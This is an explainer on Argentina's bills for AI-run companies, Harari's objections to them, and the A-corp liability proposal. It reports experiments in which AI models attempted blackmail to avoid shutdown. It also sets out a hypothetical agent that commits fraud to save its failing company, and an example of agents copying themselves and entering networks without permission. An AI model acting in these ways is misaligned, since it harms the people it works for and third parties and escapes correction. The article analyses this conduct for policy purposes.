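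The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* is a separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house. The last part of its title means "human responsibility". Deputy Marcela Marina Pagano, who wrote the bill, agrees with the government that the companies law is out of date. Her bill would let people register a low-risk company within 24 working hours, but "without ghost companies".

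Her bill would also give automated companies legal personhood and limited liability. The main difference is that each would need at least one named person, living in Argentina, who answers for the lawful operation of its AI system and for the company's obligations to consumers, workers and the tax authorities. If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, the directors and shareholders who allowed this would become personally liable for obligations that arose during the vacancy.

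Suppose the named person resigns on 1 March, and the owners knowingly leave the post empty until they appoint a replacement on 1 May. On 10 April the company's agent causes a $100,000 loss, but the company has only $20,000. The owners would owe the remaining $80,000 themselves. If the same loss happened on 10 May, limited liability would normally protect them again.

Pagano's bill provides for several other ways to reach people or money:

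- Automated companies above a certain size or level of risk, which later regulations would set, must insure against harm that their systems cause to others.
- Every automated company must keep records that allow a court to reconstruct its important automated decisions.
- Courts can hold shareholders, controllers or beneficiaries directly responsible if they abuse AI or an automated company to harm others or evade the law.
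- If a DAO operates anonymously, whoever controlled it in practice or benefited from it has unlimited liability.

The named person closely resembles Schiavi's human of record. But the bill doesn't require this person to understand the system or have the power to stop it, so a company could appoint a meat shield. The company could also protect that person by entering its most important AI systems in a voluntary register. This would create a presumption that the person had been careful, which a victim would have to rebut. That is generous protection in return for registering, since a registered system can be as badly supervised as any other.

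### Neither bill on December's agenda

A Senate committee discussed the government's bill in June and August. According to La Nación's *Senado*, Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the companies inspectorate, objected at the August meeting that the bill's main purpose was to let business owners "answer for nothing". The head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit defended the bill because it would give his staff direct access to information for tracing companies.

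That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, said they would seek to amend the bill to require automated companies to have responsible humans. The change would bring the bill much closer to Pagano's. iProfesional therefore warns against assuming that Congress will approve the fully automated company in the original draft.

Neither bill had become law when Congress's ordinary session ended on 30 November. Milei had already called an extraordinary session for December, in which Congress may consider only the matters he lists. El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026) gives the 11 items, which include the budget, electoral reform and incentives for large investments. Neither companies bill is on the list, so Congress cannot vote on either in December unless Milei adds it.

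### Harari's objection and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised the best-known objection to the plan. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* describes how the exchange began in the Financial Times in June. The argument went as follows:

1. Milei defended a legal framework that would give companies run by AI agents limited liability, like ordinary companies.
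2. Harari replied that a human executive who commits a crime can go to prison but an AI cannot. An AI might therefore take risks or exploit loopholes that would frighten a human, and no human decision-maker would be directly responsible.
3. By Milei's account, Harari also wrote that bankruptcy would be the equivalent of death for an AI, which would do everything in its power to avoid it.
4. In his communiqué, Milei answered that if AI-run companies are more dangerous than others, it is even more important to identify assets that their victims can claim.
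5. He then accused Harari of inconsistency: "do AIs worry or not about punishment?" If an AI risks death where a human executive risks only prison, it has more to lose and should be more careful to obey the law.

Harari also pointed out that the Dutch East India Company, to which Milei had compared his plan, burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region. Milei answered that the Dutch state had given that company the power to use military force and make treaties. The distinction is fair, since a company automated under Argentine law would have no army, but it doesn't settle who would answer for an automated company's decisions.

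### Whether bankruptcy would deter an agent

Harari's two claims are compatible. An agent could be indifferent to prison but desperate to keep its company alive. Such an agent would obey the law when a crime might ruin the company, and break it when only a crime could save the company. Suppose an agent cares about nothing but survival, and fraud would change its company's chances as follows:

| What the agent does | Chance that a healthy company survives | Chance that a failing company survives |
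|---|---|---|
| Obeys the law | 99% | 0% |
| Commits fraud | 95% | 10% |

In the healthy company, the agent refuses to commit fraud, as Milei predicts. In the failing company, it commits fraud because the company is sure to close if the agent stays honest, so the threat of dissolution can no longer deter it. A human manager there might be tempted too, but she would still risk prison.

Milei says that automated companies would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers do wrong. He adds that nobody suggested abolishing corporations even after Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. But Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, was punished too, and spent about twelve years in custody. If AI agents had made his decisions without human supervision, courts could have punished only the company.

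The best reply to Harari, which Milei didn't make, may therefore be that prosecutors could still charge a human director who commits a crime, if Milei's bill keeps that director answerable for configuring or supervising the AI. The director couldn't be one in name only and would need enough information and control to prevent the harm.

Both men also assume that the agent would want its company to survive, but it might not. An agent told to earn as much as possible by Friday has no obvious reason to keep the company going after that. The company's owner could also load the same model into a new company after the old one closed, so even a model with a point of view would have little reason to see the closure as death.

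The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. This evidence is awkward for Milei because it suggests that an agent may sometimes act as if it had something to lose, but that it protects itself by breaking the rules. The experiments also concerned the shutdown of a model, and nobody has shown that models act the same way to avoid a company's bankruptcy.

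To support his prediction that AI companies will avoid risk, Milei recalls an Isaac Asimov story in which people suspect that a scrupulously honest politician is a robot. But Asimov's robots are honest because their built-in laws put human safety first and their own survival last, not because they fear destruction. The story is a better argument for building agents that follow the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, than for threatening them with bankruptcy.

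### Whether there would be anything to seize

Milei writes that if an AI cheated him, he would rather have a company's assets to claim than "no protection at all". That preference is sensible, but a victim today can often pursue the person or ordinary company that deployed the agent. Moving the agent's activities into a separate automated company with much less money could leave the victim worse off.

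Infobae doubts that these companies would own enough assets for the scale of their business, since creditors might be able to seize only the computers. A company that rents its computing power might not own even those. Suppose a trader with $500,000 runs an agent under his own name and is liable for $200,000 of damage it causes. He can pay all of it. If he had run the agent through an automated company with $10,000, the victims would recover at most $10,000 unless a court allowed them to pursue him personally.

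Human-run companies can also lack the assets to pay court judgments against them. But automation makes it easier to do a lot of business with few assets, because the company needs no office and has no wages to pay. Pagano's insurance requirement addresses this more directly than the government's reliance on the company's own assets, although the protection would depend on where regulators set the threshold.

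Milei's argument is strongest for agents that would otherwise have no owner. But his bill is unlikely to help in those cases, because an automated company must identify the people or companies behind it to register, and an agent with nobody behind it could not meet that requirement.

### The A-corp

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a different kind of AI-run company, mainly to help identify which agent did something. In their example, set in 2030, a man lets Claude improve his home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

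The law would need two kinds of identity to deal with this. "Thin" identity ties every action an AI takes to a human. Banks similarly check who their customers are so that investigators can trace a payment to a person. Once a court knows whose agent broke into the network, it can ask whether that person was careless.

"Thick" identity marks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think this is necessary because even a careful owner may be unable to predict or watch everything an agent does. They compare this with a Walmart employee who commits murder. The law may hold Walmart liable if it could have prevented the killing, but it also punishes the employee, who could have prevented it most easily. To punish an AI agent similarly, the law must penalize whatever made the decision, not a copy with different goals.

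Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which identifiable humans own and AI agents run. The owners give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the manager can give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to buy computing power but not to borrow money. A contract or payment counts legally as the A-corp's act only if it carries the certificate, which connects the act to the A-corp and so to its owners.

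Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop because A-corps own property. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, which the A-corp would own. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals might lose those resources, so it would have reason to check carefully before sharing control. A-corps whose managers chose badly would tend to run out of money and close. Over time, the survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and the prospect of paying damages would give them a reason to take care.

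The A-corp would use its own assets to pay for harm it causes. Its owners would also be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. This protects victims less than making owners pay whenever the company's money runs out, but it avoids holding owners liable for every unforeseen harm.

The proposal partly addresses Hu and Rong's objection that today's agents have no lasting identity that a penalty could affect. Even if an A-corp replaced its models every month, a fine would reduce the resources available to whichever agents ran it next. But the threat of a fine deters the agent now in charge only if its goals depend on what the company can do later.

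Relying on competition to weed out harmful A-corps would also leave their victims to bear part of the loss. Suppose there are 100 A-corps with $10,000 each, and ten of them cause $100,000 of harm each before closing. The remaining 90 may be well run, but the victims of the ten would recover at most $100,000 of their $1 million in losses. Survival isn't reliable proof of good behaviour either, since an A-corp can also survive by hiding the harm it causes.

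An agent can also do damage without a certificate. The certificate matters when somebody wants a valid contract or payment, but MJ Rathbun could have published its attack on Shambaugh without one. In the home-internet example, the agents got onto other people's networks by entering default passwords, which would have worked with or without a certificate. The certificate would help in such cases only if websites, networks or providers of computing power refused to deal with agents that lacked one.

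Arbel and colleagues recognise that voluntary adoption will not be enough. They suggest that regulators could use control over access to American markets and computing power to deal with AI-run companies that move to countries with weak rules. They also argue against the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime. A ban would be simpler to state, but enforcing it would raise much the same problem of finding out who or what was really in charge.

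### Bans on AI personhood

The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have moved in the opposite direction from Argentina by passing laws against treating AI as a legal person. During the argument over Milei's plan, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

These bans stop an AI from becoming a legal person, but a company run by AI is already one. Rules about who may manage a company are a more direct obstacle. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be natural persons, meaning humans.

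The main objection to personhood is Schiavi's worry about "responsibility laundering". A company could pass the blame to a bot even if nobody declared the bot a person. Suppose an airline moved its customer-service chatbot into a separate automated company with $500 in the bank. In Moffatt's case, Rivers rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but here that argument would be much closer to the truth. A court could still hold the airline responsible for what its website told customers, but a customer with an $880 dispute would have one more argument to defeat.

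Pagano's rule against abusing automated companies would help that customer if he could show that the airline had set up the company to avoid its obligations. Proving this might cost more than the ticket. He could get compensation more easily if the law granted limited liability only to automated companies with enough insurance to cover the harm their agents might plausibly cause.
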